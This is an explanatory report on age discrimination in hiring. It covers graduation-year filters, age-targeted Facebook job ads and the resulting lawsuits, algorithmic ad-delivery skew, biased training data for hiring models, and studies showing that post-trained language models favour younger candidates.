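Employers can have ordinary reasons for asking about graduation year or preferring recent graduates. A firm that recruits on campuses hires students in yearly batches and needs to know when they can start. A firm that pays an entry-level salary may expect experienced people to turn it down or soon leave. A manager may want someone who learned the latest software at college. Some visa and training schemes accept only students or recent graduates.

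In most of these cases the employer could ask directly for what it wants. If the salary is low, the advertisement can state it and let applicants decide. The office manager may well prefer a smaller job near home to a better-paid one with a long commute. She might still leave after a year, but so might a 24-year-old. If the job needs particular software, the employer can test for it. A graduation-year filter would reject a 1990 graduate who uses the software every day and accept a 2016 graduate who has never opened it.

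Campus recruiting is a better reason for looking at dates, because the employer wants students. But it can find current students without setting a cut-off year in the past. Canvas has a separate filter for people currently enrolled as undergraduates or graduate students, which would include a 50-year-old undergraduate. On LinkedIn, Boolean Strings found that searching for future graduation dates reliably returned current students.

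Filtering by graduation year is often cheaper than these alternatives. A test costs the employer money and takes up applicants' time, whereas the year is already in the database, and an employer can use it to remove thousands of people in a second. This probably explains the filter's appeal better than any belief about what older workers can do. The saving is smallest for visa and training schemes whose rules include the date, because the employer can ask applicants whether they are eligible without collecting the year.

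## Advertisements and rejection rules that use age itself

For years, Facebook let employers target advertisements by age directly, so they did not need a stand-in such as graduation year. Everyone who joined had to give a birth date, and each advertiser had to set an age range for the people who would see an advertisement. The default range covered all adults, and an employer could narrow it from a drop-down menu.

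In December 2017 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica and The New York Times reported that dozens of leading employers had used such settings to limit job advertisements to certain ages. HubSpot, a marketing software company, had asked Facebook to show its advertisement for a social media director to people aged 27 to 40. That month Mark Edelstein, a 58-year-old social-media marketing strategist in St. Louis, looked through the advertisements Facebook had shown him. They included a HubSpot offer of free infographic templates but not the job, for which he said he would "absolutely" have applied.

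ProPublica's reporters found the age ranges almost by accident, while collecting Facebook advertisements from readers for a project on political campaigns. Many of the advertisements came with a notice from Facebook explaining why the user was seeing them. Only people inside an age range saw the advertisement and could send it in. The collection can't show what share of job advertisements had an age limit, but it shows how precisely some employers set one.

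| Employer | Job advertised | Ages | Employer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | Part-time package handler | 18–24 | Part of a broader recruitment strategy |
| State Farm | General hiring promotion | 19–35 | Part of a broader recruitment strategy |
| Verizon | Financial analyst | 25–36 | None |
| HubSpot | Social media director | 27–40 | A mistake |
| Amazon | Distribution centre worker | 18–50 | Had corrected the advertisements |
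| Facebook | Careers at Facebook | 25–60 | Part of a broader recruitment strategy |
| Goldman Sachs | Entry-level analyst | 18–64 | Older people click but almost never apply |

The first three ranges excluded everyone the ADEA protects, and HubSpot's excluded all of them except 40-year-olds. The 58-year-old office manager could have been shown only the last two advertisements. Google and LinkedIn also allowed this. ProPublica bought job advertisements on both platforms that excluded people over 40, and the companies approved them instantly. LinkedIn then began to require employers who set an age range to affirm that the advertisement did not discriminate.

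### The defence that the job was advertised elsewhere

Several employers compared their Facebook advertisements to ones in *Teen Vogue* or AARP's magazine, which also have readers of a particular age. ProPublica pointed out that anyone can buy *Teen Vogue*, whereas a Facebook user outside the targeted age range never learns the advertisement exists.

The defence is stronger when the employer also posts the job where anyone can look. HubSpot had listed its vacancy on LinkedIn and two other sites, so Edelstein could have found it by searching. He lost only the chance of coming across it, though HubSpot paid to give younger people that chance. The defence is weaker for jobs whose likely applicants don't search such sites. A hospital recruiter told ProPublica that nurses are less likely to use LinkedIn, and many hourly workers have no résumé but check Facebook constantly.

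Goldman Sachs defended the age limit on its advertisements as a way to save money. About a quarter of the people who clicked on its untargeted advertisements were 65 or older, but people of that age almost never applied for the analyst job. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told ProPublica that the ADEA lets employers consider reasonable factors that correlate with age, such as cost, provided they don't rely on age explicitly. Goldman's defense looks weak by that test, because it used an explicit age limit to cut the cost.

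Lawyers disagreed about the practice as a whole. Debra Katz, who represents victims of discrimination, called it "blatantly unlawful". Kraham and Fask, writing for a law firm that represents employers, argued in *Facebook Settles Claims Alleging Discriminatory Ad Targeting* that an employer may lawfully place advertisements in selected locations if the wording is neutral. That view depends on the old idea that an advertisement has a location. The head of an agency that places recruitment advertisements said clients sometimes asked for age limits because they needed "younger blood".

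### The 2019 settlement

As the 2017 report came out, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, filed a class action in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of its members and all Facebook users aged 40 or over who might have missed job advertisements. In January 2018 the union and several older workers also filed a charge against Facebook at the EEOC, the formal complaint normally required before a federal discrimination suit. Facebook soon stopped employers from excluding some demographic groups, but according to Twin Cities PBS's *Facebook May Have Kept Older Workers From Seeing Job Ads*, it at first still let them exclude people by age.

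That changed in March 2019, when Facebook settled the union's charge along with four other cases about race, sex and housing. Under the terms described in the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), anyone advertising a job, a home or credit on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger would have to use a separate portal. Advertisers there could not target people by age, gender, postcode or any option that appeared to relate to a protected trait, and each advertisement would have to cover a radius of at least 15 miles. Facebook agreed to redirect advertisers who tried to go around the portal.

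Facebook also agreed that Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an employer's list of people and finds other users who resemble them, would no longer consider age in ads for jobs, housing and credit. These terms covered how advertisers could choose an audience. Facebook also agreed to bring in researchers and civil rights groups to study possible unintended bias in the algorithms themselves.

### How delivery skews without an age setting

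An employer that pays for 50,000 views from an eligible audience of 500,000 leaves the platform to decide who sees the advertisement. Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, makes that choice through an auction each time it has a space to fill on someone's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

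total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer advertises the office manager's job to all adults and bids $10 a click, and the quality score is 0.05. The platform predicts a 2% chance that a certain 30-year-old man will click and a 1.5% chance for the 58-year-old woman. The advertisement is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 in his auction and 10 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.20 in hers. If the best rival advertisement is worth 0.22 in both, he sees the job and she sees the rival. The difference of half a percentage point in predicted click rates determines who sees the job, even though nobody entered an age.

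Meta acknowledges in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an advertisement even when age targeting is unavailable. Its delivery predictions draw on past behaviour, such as clicking on an advertisement or engaging with a page, and this behaviour differs by age.

The skew need not favour the young. If Goldman's figures are typical, an employer who pays for clicks may reach many older people, while one who pays for completed applications may reach few. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) list competition from other advertisers among the main causes of skew, because a platform trying to stretch a budget will avoid users whose price others have bid up. Lambrecht and Tucker, whom they cite, found that advertisements for science and technology careers went mostly to men because women were more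 expensive to reach.

Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested Special Ad Audiences, the version of Lookalike Audiences that Facebook introduced for jobs, housing and credit after the settlement. They built one audience from a list of 11,000 random users and another from Facebook employees, then ran the same generic job advertisement to both. The audience built from employees was mostly male and aged 25 to 34. The tool evidently reproduced the age of the people on the list through other similarities.

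Next they kept the audience built from random users, which they expected to be roughly balanced by age, and changed the job. One advertisement linked to supermarket vacancies on Indeed and another to vacancies in artificial intelligence. Facebook showed the supermarket advertisement mostly to people aged 35 and over, and the artificial intelligence one almost exclusively to people under 35. Because the audience was the same, the difference must come from the subject of the advertisements and how Facebook delivered them. Facebook may have been right that younger users were likelier to click, but a 50-year-old machine-learning engineer might not see the advertisement because of what other people her age usually click on.

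Some of the skew can arise before anyone clicks on an advertisement. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found signs that Facebook automatically classifies an advertisement's image, and that this can skew delivery from the start of a run. They measured skew by race and gender. If the same happens with age, an employer who illustrates a vacancy with a smiling 25-year-old, much as Verizon did, could unintentionally lose older viewers.

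The most recent figures on age come from a charge that Real Women in Trucking (2022), a non-profit group representing women truck drivers, filed against Meta at the EEOC in December 2022. The charge listed about 80 advertisements from Meta's public archive, according to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022). People aged 55 or older made up 11% of the audience for one advertisement, for truck drivers in North Carolina, but 28% of the Facebook users interested in job hunting. If the 28% share also holds in North Carolina, a job hunter aged 55 or older was about a third as likely to see the advertisement as a younger one (11/28 divided by 89/72 is 0.32).

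Land Line's *Trucking group says Facebook's targeted ads have 'dramatic' level of discrimination* quotes the group's claim that 99% of the audience for some advertisements meant for all ages was under 55. The group chose its examples to make a case, and an interest in job hunting doesn't reliably indicate an interest in driving a truck. Still, the 99% figure is hard to explain by interest alone when so many job hunters are over 54. The discrimination charge was still pending a year later, when AARP's legal foundation joined it.

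### Meta's correction, and whether it covers age

Meta built its Variance Reduction System, which is meant to reduce such skews, to settle a federal case about housing advertisements. It extended the system to American job advertisements in October 2023, according to its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). While an advertisement runs, the system compares the mix of groups who have seen it with the mix eligible to see it, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer.

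The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's eligible share and its actual share. For age in the trucking example, with 28% as the eligible share, it is ½ × (|0.28 − 0.11| + |0.72 − 0.89|) = 0.17. The housing settlement required Meta to keep the measure below 0.10 for most advertisements.

It is uncertain whether anyone makes that calculation for age. In January 2023, Meta described age as part of the design but said the first version would cover gender and estimated race. Corpus and Koenecke write that the system also adjusts for age, but Imana and colleagues' compliance formulas include only gender and race. Imana and colleagues audited the system for those two traits by running the same advertisements with and without it. They found that it reduced skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

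Imana and colleagues got better results by splitting the budget among separate campaigns, one for each group. An employer could easily use this method to reach older workers if the platform let it direct one campaign at people over 40. But platforms no longer allow age targeting for American job advertisements, which prevents employers from reserving money to reach older workers as well as from excluding them.

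No court supervised the system's use for jobs either. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026, but the settlement covered housing, and Meta extended the system to employment voluntarily. Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, from October 2026, reports that the Dutch human rights institute found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements. The lawyer it interviews describes a test in which the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to run real vacancies with neutral words and pictures, and the same test would work for age.

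### Section 230

In the United States, platforms can also defend themselves under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If an employer posts "no one over 55 need apply", the employer is liable for the words, not the platform. Facebook argued that the same applies to targeting, because advertisers write the advertisements and choose who sees them.

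Courts have asked whether the platform helped create the unlawful content. The leading case, from 2008, concerned Roommates.com, a website for people renting out rooms. The site made users state the sex, sexual orientation and family status they wanted in a tenant, then used the answers to decide which listings to show. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site was partly responsible for the discrimination and so lost its immunity. A site keeps its immunity if it only gives users a neutral tool that some of them misuse.

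The Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) applied this to housing advertisements. Facebook had identified people in protected groups and given advertisers an easy way to exclude them, so it had done more than pass on someone else's words. One judge dissented. The decision is unpublished, so other courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it. Facebook had agreed to remove the options before the plaintiff sued, according to MediaPost's *Courts Side Against Meta In Battles Over Discriminatory Ads*, but this did not protect it from the suit.

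The most detailed ruling on age is the California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Samantha Liapes, who was 48, wanted life insurance but did not see advertisements that insurers had limited to younger people, one of them to ages 25 to 45. She sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate intentionally among customers. She alleged that Facebook made every advertiser choose an age range, advised them to narrow it, and ran a delivery algorithm that relied heavily on age even when the advertiser had set no limit. The court rejected Facebook's argument that its tools were neutral and at most had a disparate impact. It held that Liapes could claim intentional discrimination and that Facebook could not claim immunity for a system it had designed itself.

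Both courts were deciding only whether the cases could go ahead, and they assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Neither case concerned jobs. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, the law professor Goldman accuses the California court of taking shortcuts, partly because it ignored that insurers routinely set prices by age. That objection carries little weight for jobs, since employers have no comparable freedom to vary their offers by age.

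Job seekers face a harder problem if Meta's system predicts clicks from behaviour alone, because the California court's reasoning depended on an algorithm that used age. Meta could then argue that its system is neutral and that any skew is disparate impact, which the Unruh Act does not cover. Taking age out of the inputs may therefore have improved Meta's legal position more than older workers' chances of seeing a job ad. Claims under the ADEA face an earlier obstacle, because the Act makes employers and employment agencies liable and does not mention advertising platforms. The union's lawyers argued that Facebook was in effect an employment agency because it helped employers find candidates and plan their advertising.

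### A birth date and an automatic rejection

Unlike someone who never saw the advertisement, an applicant rejected by software at least knows that she applied, and in one case this was enough to expose the rejection rule.

iTutorGroup, a group of three companies, sold online English lessons to students in China and hired tutors in the United States to teach from home. In 2022 the EEOC sued it under the ADEA. Duane Morris' *EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software* (2023) summarises the complaint, which dates the events to early 2020. Wendy Pincus gave her birth date on the application and got an immediate rejection. About a day later, HR Dive reports, she applied again with identical information except for a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

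According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to follow a rule that fits on one line:

reject if (female and aged 55 or over) or (male and aged 60 or over)

The EEOC counted more than 200 qualified applicants whom the company rejected because of their age. The rule would have rejected the 58-year-old office manager but not a man born on the same day. It did not exclude people in their forties, whom the ADEA also protects.

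As the EEOC described it, the rule involved no machine learning. Someone chose two age cutoffs and typed them in. A model trained on past hires would have needed data on earlier applicants, and it might have lowered older applicants' scores by an amount that varied with the rest of the application. Law firms and journalists still often present this as a case about artificial intelligence, as the title of Duane Morris' article does.

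One pair of applications was so revealing because a written rule gives the same result for the same inputs. If only the birth date changes and the result flips, the date must be the reason, unless a person stepped in between. With a learned model, the new date might move a score from 61 to 64, which could leave the applicant below the cut-off both times, and she would learn nothing. A tester would need many pairs to see the pattern.

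Pincus could not have worked out the exact age limit from her two applications, but a few more would have been enough. A tester who knows that a rule has a single age limit somewhere from 41 to 70 can apply with an age in the middle of that range, use the result to rule out half of it, and repeat. This takes at most five applications for each sex.

The company denied the allegations and settled in August 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among the rejected applicants. An equal split among 200 people would be $1,825 each. The settlement also included other relief and took the form of a consent decree, which a court approves and can enforce. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the rule existed.

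## How scarce and biased data on older workers produce biased models

A model trained on an employer's past staff can reject most older applicants without a written age limit like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used. Its developer supplies examples of people, each labeled with the outcome the model should predict, such as whether the person got an interview or did well in the job. The model learns which application details went with success and uses them to score new applicants. Three faults in the examples can lead a model to reject older people. Older people may make up a smaller share of the examples than of the applicants the model will judge, which is known as under-representation. The labels may record how managers treated older people rather than how well those people worked. A detail that predicts success for a 28-year-old may also be no use for predicting it for a 58-year-old.

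### A worked example

Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 people it hired for office jobs, 950 of them younger and 50 older. The model's only input is whether each person held a recent software certificate when they applied; their age is not included. Half of the younger people held a certificate, and 70% of those did well in the job, compared with 40% of the younger people without one. Only 20% of the older people held a certificate, but 60% did well with or without one, perhaps because those without one had learned the software at work.

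The model pools everyone and calculates two success rates:

with a certificate: (475 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.60) ÷ 485 = 0.70

without a certificate: (475 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.60) ÷ 515 = 0.42

If the firm interviews applicants who score at least 0.50, the certificate alone determines who gets an interview. Half of the younger applicants pass, compared with a fifth of the older ones. The impact ratio, which is the older group's selection rate divided by the younger group's, is 0.40. A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign of discrimination.

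The score of 0.42 is about right for younger people without a certificate but far too low for older ones, 60% of whom do well. Older people account for only 40 of the 515 records the score is based on. The firm is unlikely to notice because the model's overall error rate is 36%, close to the 35% rate for younger people, even though the rate for older people is 56%.

Using the model then makes the records worse. If the next 1,000 applicants have the same mix and the firm hires everyone who passes, it will take on 475 younger people and 10 older ones. Older people will make up about 2% of its new records, down from 5%. All ten will have a certificate, so the firm will never find out that older people without one do well.

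If the firm had instead hired 500 people from each group, and they had performed at the same rates as before, the estimate for people without a certificate would rise to 0.52 and everybody would pass. Older people must make up about 38% of the records before that estimate reaches 0.50 and the exclusion ends. If they made up a quarter of both the firm's applicants and its records, they would not be under-represented in the usual sense, but the firm would still turn down four in five of its older applicants.

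Developers who cannot find more older people may count the ones they have several times. Counting each of the 50 older people ten times, and each younger person about half, gives the same 0.52. But the estimate now depends largely on 40 people. If 22 of them had done well instead of 24, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would be 0.49 and the exclusion would return.

Even with plenty of records, the balanced model gives younger and older people without a certificate the same score, 0.52, although the certificate means different things for the two groups. That score lets through the younger people, only 40% of whom do well, so the firm may think the balanced model is worse at picking staff. A model that also used age would accurately score the younger people at 0.40 and the older people at 0.60, but the firm would then be scoring people by age.

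Balancing the training data by age does not correct biased labels. Suppose the firm has 500 people from each group and the older staff perform as well as before, but their managers marked only 45% of them as successful. The estimate for applicants without a certificate falls to 0.43, and four in five older applicants fail again. Adding more records with the same bias would not correct the estimate.

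| The firm's records | Score with certificate | Score without | Younger who pass | Older who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 younger, 50 older | 0.70 | 0.42 | 50% | 20% |
| 500 of each | 0.67 | 0.52 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 of each, managers underrate older staff | 0.63 | 0.43 | 50% | 20% |

Age was not an input to the model in any of these cases, so an employer cannot fix them by deleting the age column. The certificate is a weak proxy for age, since 400 of the 650 people without one in the balanced records are older. If the records also include graduation years, a model can learn to treat early graduates separately, much as if age were an input. This would help older applicants if the labels were fair, because the model would score them at 0.60, but with the managers' biased labels it would score them all at 0.45 and reject every one, including those with a certificate.

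### Who is missing from the records

One of the few direct counts of older people in AI data concerns photographs. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the documentation of 92 face-image datasets cited in face recognition research. Only 24 contained any information about age. Five gave an age range that included people over 65, and one of those included people over 85.

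The other 87 may still have included people over 65, since 68 gave no ages and some gave only an average or an open-ended category such as "31 and above". But where the documentation gave an age range, the oldest person was 56 on average, and a quarter of the 24 collections used undergraduates.

These figures are several years old and have little direct bearing on résumé software. Park and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the images worked worse for older people, and the ICO saw no employer applying AI to biometric data. How the gap arose is more useful for understanding hiring. Researchers photographed people who were easy to reach, and most did not record their subjects' ages, so later users could not check who was missing.

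Professional profiles are closer to what hiring software reads, but they over-represent younger people, white-collar and technical jobs, and large established firms, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), an economics paper that uses them to track technical staff. Its data come from Revelio Labs, which compiles such profiles and warns that the raw data do not accurately represent a company's workforce. Revelio corrects for this by weighting people by occupation and location, and its explanation of the weights does not mention age. Weighting by occupation makes each warehouse worker with a profile count for more, but if those workers are mostly young, older ones remain under-represented.

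Older people also seem less willing to share this kind of data. Sinibaldi (2026) reports a survey experiment in which 4,000 working people could supply information by sharing a LinkedIn profile, uploading or copying in a résumé, or answering questions. Of those aged 18 to 49, 14% shared a profile and 6% uploaded a résumé, compared with 8% and 3% of those aged 50 or over. The older group made up 45% of participants but only about a third of those who shared a profile. Participants were answering a survey, not applying for a job, and some may have had a profile but preferred not to share it in a survey. Still, a developer who built a data set from volunteers' profiles could expect a similar skew.

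The gap is widest at Barcelona's job agency, the public employment service with the seven-stage process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found nobody aged 55 or over in the agency's roughly 497,000 records, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's active labour force. A proportional share would have been about 77,500 records.

Galdón-Clavell gives several possible causes. Older people may not have registered, the agency's searches or the employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have cut off the data at that age while storing or cleaning it. A complete absence looks more like a cut-off than a preference. Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, and recruiters who favour people of 53 do not normally exclude everyone of 57. But the agency's search software let staff filter by age, and the agency kept no record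 of when they did.

Whatever the cause, a developer who trained a model on this file would have no examples of people over 55. The developer would see little sign of a problem in the statistics, because the oldest group left in the file did well. The file would also omit anyone blocked by an online form, as any employer's records would.

### What the labels record

A label such as "invited to interview" reflects any bias in the decisions of the people who sent the invitations. The best evidence on how employers treat older applicants comes from correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications from invented people, change one signal and compare the replies. To signal age, they usually change the graduation year.

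In a 2019 study of this kind, Neumark, Burn and Button sent about 40,000 applications to real vacancies from invented applicants aged about 30, 50 or 65. Women applied for administrative jobs, men for security and janitorial jobs, and both for retail sales. Employers offering administrative jobs called back 14.4% of the women aged about 30, 10.3% of those aged about 50 and 7.6% of those aged about 65. In retail, the callback rate was about 36% lower for the oldest women than for the youngest women, and about 30% lower for the oldest men than for the youngest men. The evidence for men was less consistent overall, particularly in security and janitorial work.

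On these figures, the 58-year-old office manager could expect between half and three-quarters as many calls as a 30-year-old with a matching résumé. An employer that trains a model on such callbacks will label the older women as less suitable, even though the researchers made the applications equivalent.

Lippens pooled many correspondence experiments in a meta-analysis and found that hiring discrimination against older applicants is even stronger in Europe than in the United States. The meta-analysis found no clear sign that this discrimination has changed in recent years, so an employer cannot assume that newer labels will be fairer.

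Burn, Button and colleagues (2022), in *Does Ageist Language in Job Ads Predict Age Discrimination in Hiring?*, analyzed the text of more than 11,000 advertisements from the American experiment to find out which beliefs lay behind the rejections. They grouped common stereotypes about older workers, drawn from research in industrial psychology, under health, personality and skill. They then used software to measure how closely the wording of each advertisement related to the stereotypes, so an employer's phrase could count without matching a fixed list. They checked whether employers who used such wording were more likely to call the younger applicant but not the older one.

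Wording related to all three kinds of stereotype predicted discrimination against older men, but only wording about personality predicted it against older women. This is a little odd, because the original experiment found clearer discrimination against older women. Employers who turn down older men may tend to hold particular beliefs about the job that show in their advertisements, while employers may turn down older women whatever their advertisements say. The study cannot settle whether this explanation is right, and it covers only beliefs expressed in the advertisements.

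An employer's wording can also hide the discrimination that goes with it. Burn and colleagues set this out in a simple model:

older hires ÷ younger hires = relative hiring rate × (older applicants ÷ younger applicants)

An employer can halve the number of older people it hires by hiring older applicants at half the rate, or by writing an advertisement that deters half of the older people who would have applied and then treating everyone who applies alike. In the second case, hiring rates in the employer's records are equal, so the labels look fair even though older people are scarce in the data. Burn and colleagues conclude that their estimates are a lower bound for this reason.

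Some of the same researchers then tested whether advertisements put older people off. In *Help Really Wanted?*, Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2022) created advertisements for administrative, retail and security jobs with wording from real ones. Stereotyped wording drew fewer older applicants, even when it did not mention age.

Employers in some countries used to state their age preferences openly. Until Austria banned the practice in 2004, more than 30% of vacancies there gave an upper age limit, mostly between 40 and 55, according to *Too Old for This Job?* (2026). Hiring records from those years contain few older hires because the limits kept older people out. Few employers would train a model on data that old, but the study uses a firm's earlier advertisements for an occupation to estimate the age limit its later ones would probably have had. A model that reads the firm and the job title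 could in principle pick up the same pattern, even when the text gives no age limit.

Even accurate labels can carry discrimination forward. Austria's public employment service built a model to predict how soon job seekers would find work, so it could decide who should get support. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* explains that the predictions reflected existing labour market inequalities, including those by age. One version gave fewer points to people over 30, according to Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled*. The service tested the model in 2019, but by 2025 a data protection dispute had kept it out of regular use.

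If employers are slow to hire older people, a low score for an older person is a correct forecast. But it would be a poor reason for an employer to reject her, because it predicts how other employers will behave, not how well she will work. The managers in the worked example made a different mistake by labelling their own staff wrongly. Checking labels against the facts would catch that mistake but not the Austrian problem.

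### Details that change meaning with age

Even when the training data has enough older people and fair labels, the same résumé entry can mean different things at different ages. For example, fifteen years of experience may be the whole career of a 37-year-old, but a 58-year-old with 36 years of experience may list only fifteen because she cut her early jobs to look younger.

Descriptions of old jobs differ too, because people rewrite them. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, an economics study of monthly copies of American LinkedIn profiles, found that just under a fifth of established users had changed the title or description of a job after leaving it. People were much more likely to change employers around the time of these edits. Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 LinkedIn Users Is Rewriting Their Past Work History* (2026) reports that the edits were especially common among younger workers.

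A younger applicant may therefore describe a job from 2018 in the vocabulary of 2026, while an older one keeps her original wording. Software that compares their résumés with a new job description would find more matches in the younger applicant's. The study did not test whether this changes anyone's score, but a vendor could easily do so.

A model may also learn from how often people change jobs. AARP, citing its research with the Burning Glass Institute, reports that older workers are 62% less likely than younger ones to change employers in a given year. A model trained mainly on young staff might associate success with changing jobs every two or three years, and would then give a lower score to someone who had been promoted repeatedly within one firm for twenty years. A model trained on other records might learn to value long service, so the effect need not disadvantage older people.

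A detail in an application can also change in meaning after a model is trained. AARP's *Employers, Take Note* (2025) reports that workers aged 50 and over accounted for 19% of technology sessions on LinkedIn Learning, an online training service, in 2022 and 27% in 2025. If more older applicants now have recent certificates, a model trained on 2022 records will have had too few examples of such applicants to predict how well they do.

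### Real differences in skill or pay

An employer could answer that older applicants do worse because, on average, they lack the right skills or want more money. The worked example cannot rule this out, because its records alone cannot show whether the managers were biased. If only 45% of the older staff had really done well, fair managers would have produced the same records as the biased ones, and the score of 0.43 would be right.

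Correspondence studies avoid part of the difficulty because researchers control what the résumés contain. If older applicants get fewer calls than younger ones with equivalent applications, listed skills cannot explain the gap. Employers may still be guessing about unlisted skills. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to a presumed average for their group. Burn and colleagues cite a survey in which employers thought older workers were less able to learn new tasks, less flexible and less ambitious.

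In the CV experiment by Stephany and colleagues, listing AI skills made up for some or all of the older candidates' disadvantage. This suggests that such guesses about skills matter, because naming a skill should have made less difference if participants had disliked older candidates whatever their skills. But employers can check these guesses with a test, and a model given the result does not need to infer the skill from how recently someone studied.

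The objection is stronger for jobs whose demands are harder on older people, such as the heavy lifting that Burn and colleagues mention. But an employer can ask whether an applicant can lift the load, and many 58-year-olds can.

Pay is harder to test as a reason for rejection. Invented applicants normally name no salary before the first call, so an employer who turns them down over pay is assuming what they would ask for. That is more reasonable for a senior post, where pay is negotiable, than for the retail and security jobs in the experiment, where the employer largely sets the wage. There is less support for the related worry that older people will soon leave. AARP quotes an estimate that the average 69-year-old worker will stay with their current employer for four more years, longer than someone early in their career.

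Low selection rates are not a reliable measure of low skill. In the Barcelona records, candidates with degrees or higher vocational training had shortlisting rates about 40% below those of high-school graduates. Galdón-Clavell suggests that the agency was filling entry-level vacancies or that its filters penalised overqualified people. The records held no data on skills or experience, and the agency did not systematically track what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer. A model trained on those shortlists would have learned to reproduce the staff's choices, without data to test whether those choices were good.

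To check whether its model is right about older people, an employer needs outcomes that don't depend on a manager's opinion, such as error rates, sales or work test results, including for some of the people the model would reject. The firm in the example could interview a few randomly chosen applicants who scored below the cut-off, hire some of them and see how they do. If about 60% of the older ones succeeded, it would know that the score of 0.42 was too low for them. It would need several dozen such hires to be reasonably sure, which is a lot for a small firm but not for one that hires thousands of people a year.

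## What tests of AI screeners show about age

An employer can now screen applicants without any hiring records of its own. It gives a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, a job description and some résumés, and asks whom to interview. The model was not trained on the firm's past hires, so it cannot have learned from its managers' decisions. Whatever it has learned about older workers comes from the text its developer trained it on and from the developer's later attempts to make it useful. Researchers test how these models treat older applicants by adapting the correspondence study to software.

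### One candidate, two graduation years

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, report the most thorough test of this kind. They wrote 760 short vacancies, ten for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, and invented two candidates for each. They based the titles, degrees and skills on patterns in millions of real vacancies and online profiles. Each profile had only a name, a job title, a degree, a school with a graduation year, and a few skills. The model had to choose one candidate to interview.

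The researchers then made eight versions of one candidate in each pair. The name suggested a black or white man or woman, and the graduation year suggested an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58, assuming that everyone graduates at 22. The oldest candidates therefore had degrees from 1990, like the 58-year-old office manager. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the rewritten candidate listed first in ten and second in the other ten. That makes 760 × 8 × 20 = 121,600 choices. Because the younger and older versions had the same skills and were compared with the same candidate, any consistent difference between their results comes from the graduation year.

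All ten models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The researchers tested each one before and after post-training, which teaches a raw language model to follow instructions. Employers would normally use the post-trained version. The table shows how much more often each model chose the older candidates than the younger ones, in rounded percentage points. A minus sign means that it chose the older ones less often.

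| Model (developer) | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −6 | −13 |
| Granite 4 (IBM) | 0 | −10 |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | −5 | −9 |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | −2 | −6 |
| Moonlight (Moonshot AI) | 0 | −5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 (Nvidia) | 0 | −5 |
| Ernie 4.5 (Baidu) | 0 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | −1 | −2 |
| Falcon H1 (Technology Innovation Institute) | −4 | −2 |
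| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | −3 | −1 |

After post-training, all ten models chose older candidates less often than younger ones, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. The gap widened in eight models and narrowed slightly in the other two, Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5. The average gap rose from 2.1 points before post-training to 5.7 after.

If a model picks the rewritten candidates half the time overall, a total difference of 5.7 points means about 53 interviews in 100 for the younger versions and 47 for the older ones. Small differences in score have proportionally larger effects when an employer picks a few people from the top of a list of hundreds. Suppose that scores in both age groups follow bell curves of the same width, with the older group's curve shifted down just enough to produce the 53–47 split. If the model then picks the top 2% of a pool with equal numbers from each group, about 25 in 1,000 younger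 applicants get through and about 15 in 1,000 older ones.

Qualifications still mattered far more than age. How well the candidate matched the job explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, while race, sex and age together explained 1.6%. Before post-training, job match explained only 9.3%, so post-training had made the models much better at matching candidates to jobs.

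The improvement may be connected with the bias. The Allen Institute publishes its Olmo model at several points during post-training, so the researchers could see when the gap grew. It was 5.1 points in the raw model and 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. After two later stages that reward better answers, it was 9.3. Olmo also improved most at matching candidates to jobs during supervised fine-tuning. Results from one model are only a hint about the other nine, but a plausible one, because developers often use the same public collections of examples. That could explain why models from different companies are biased in the same direction.

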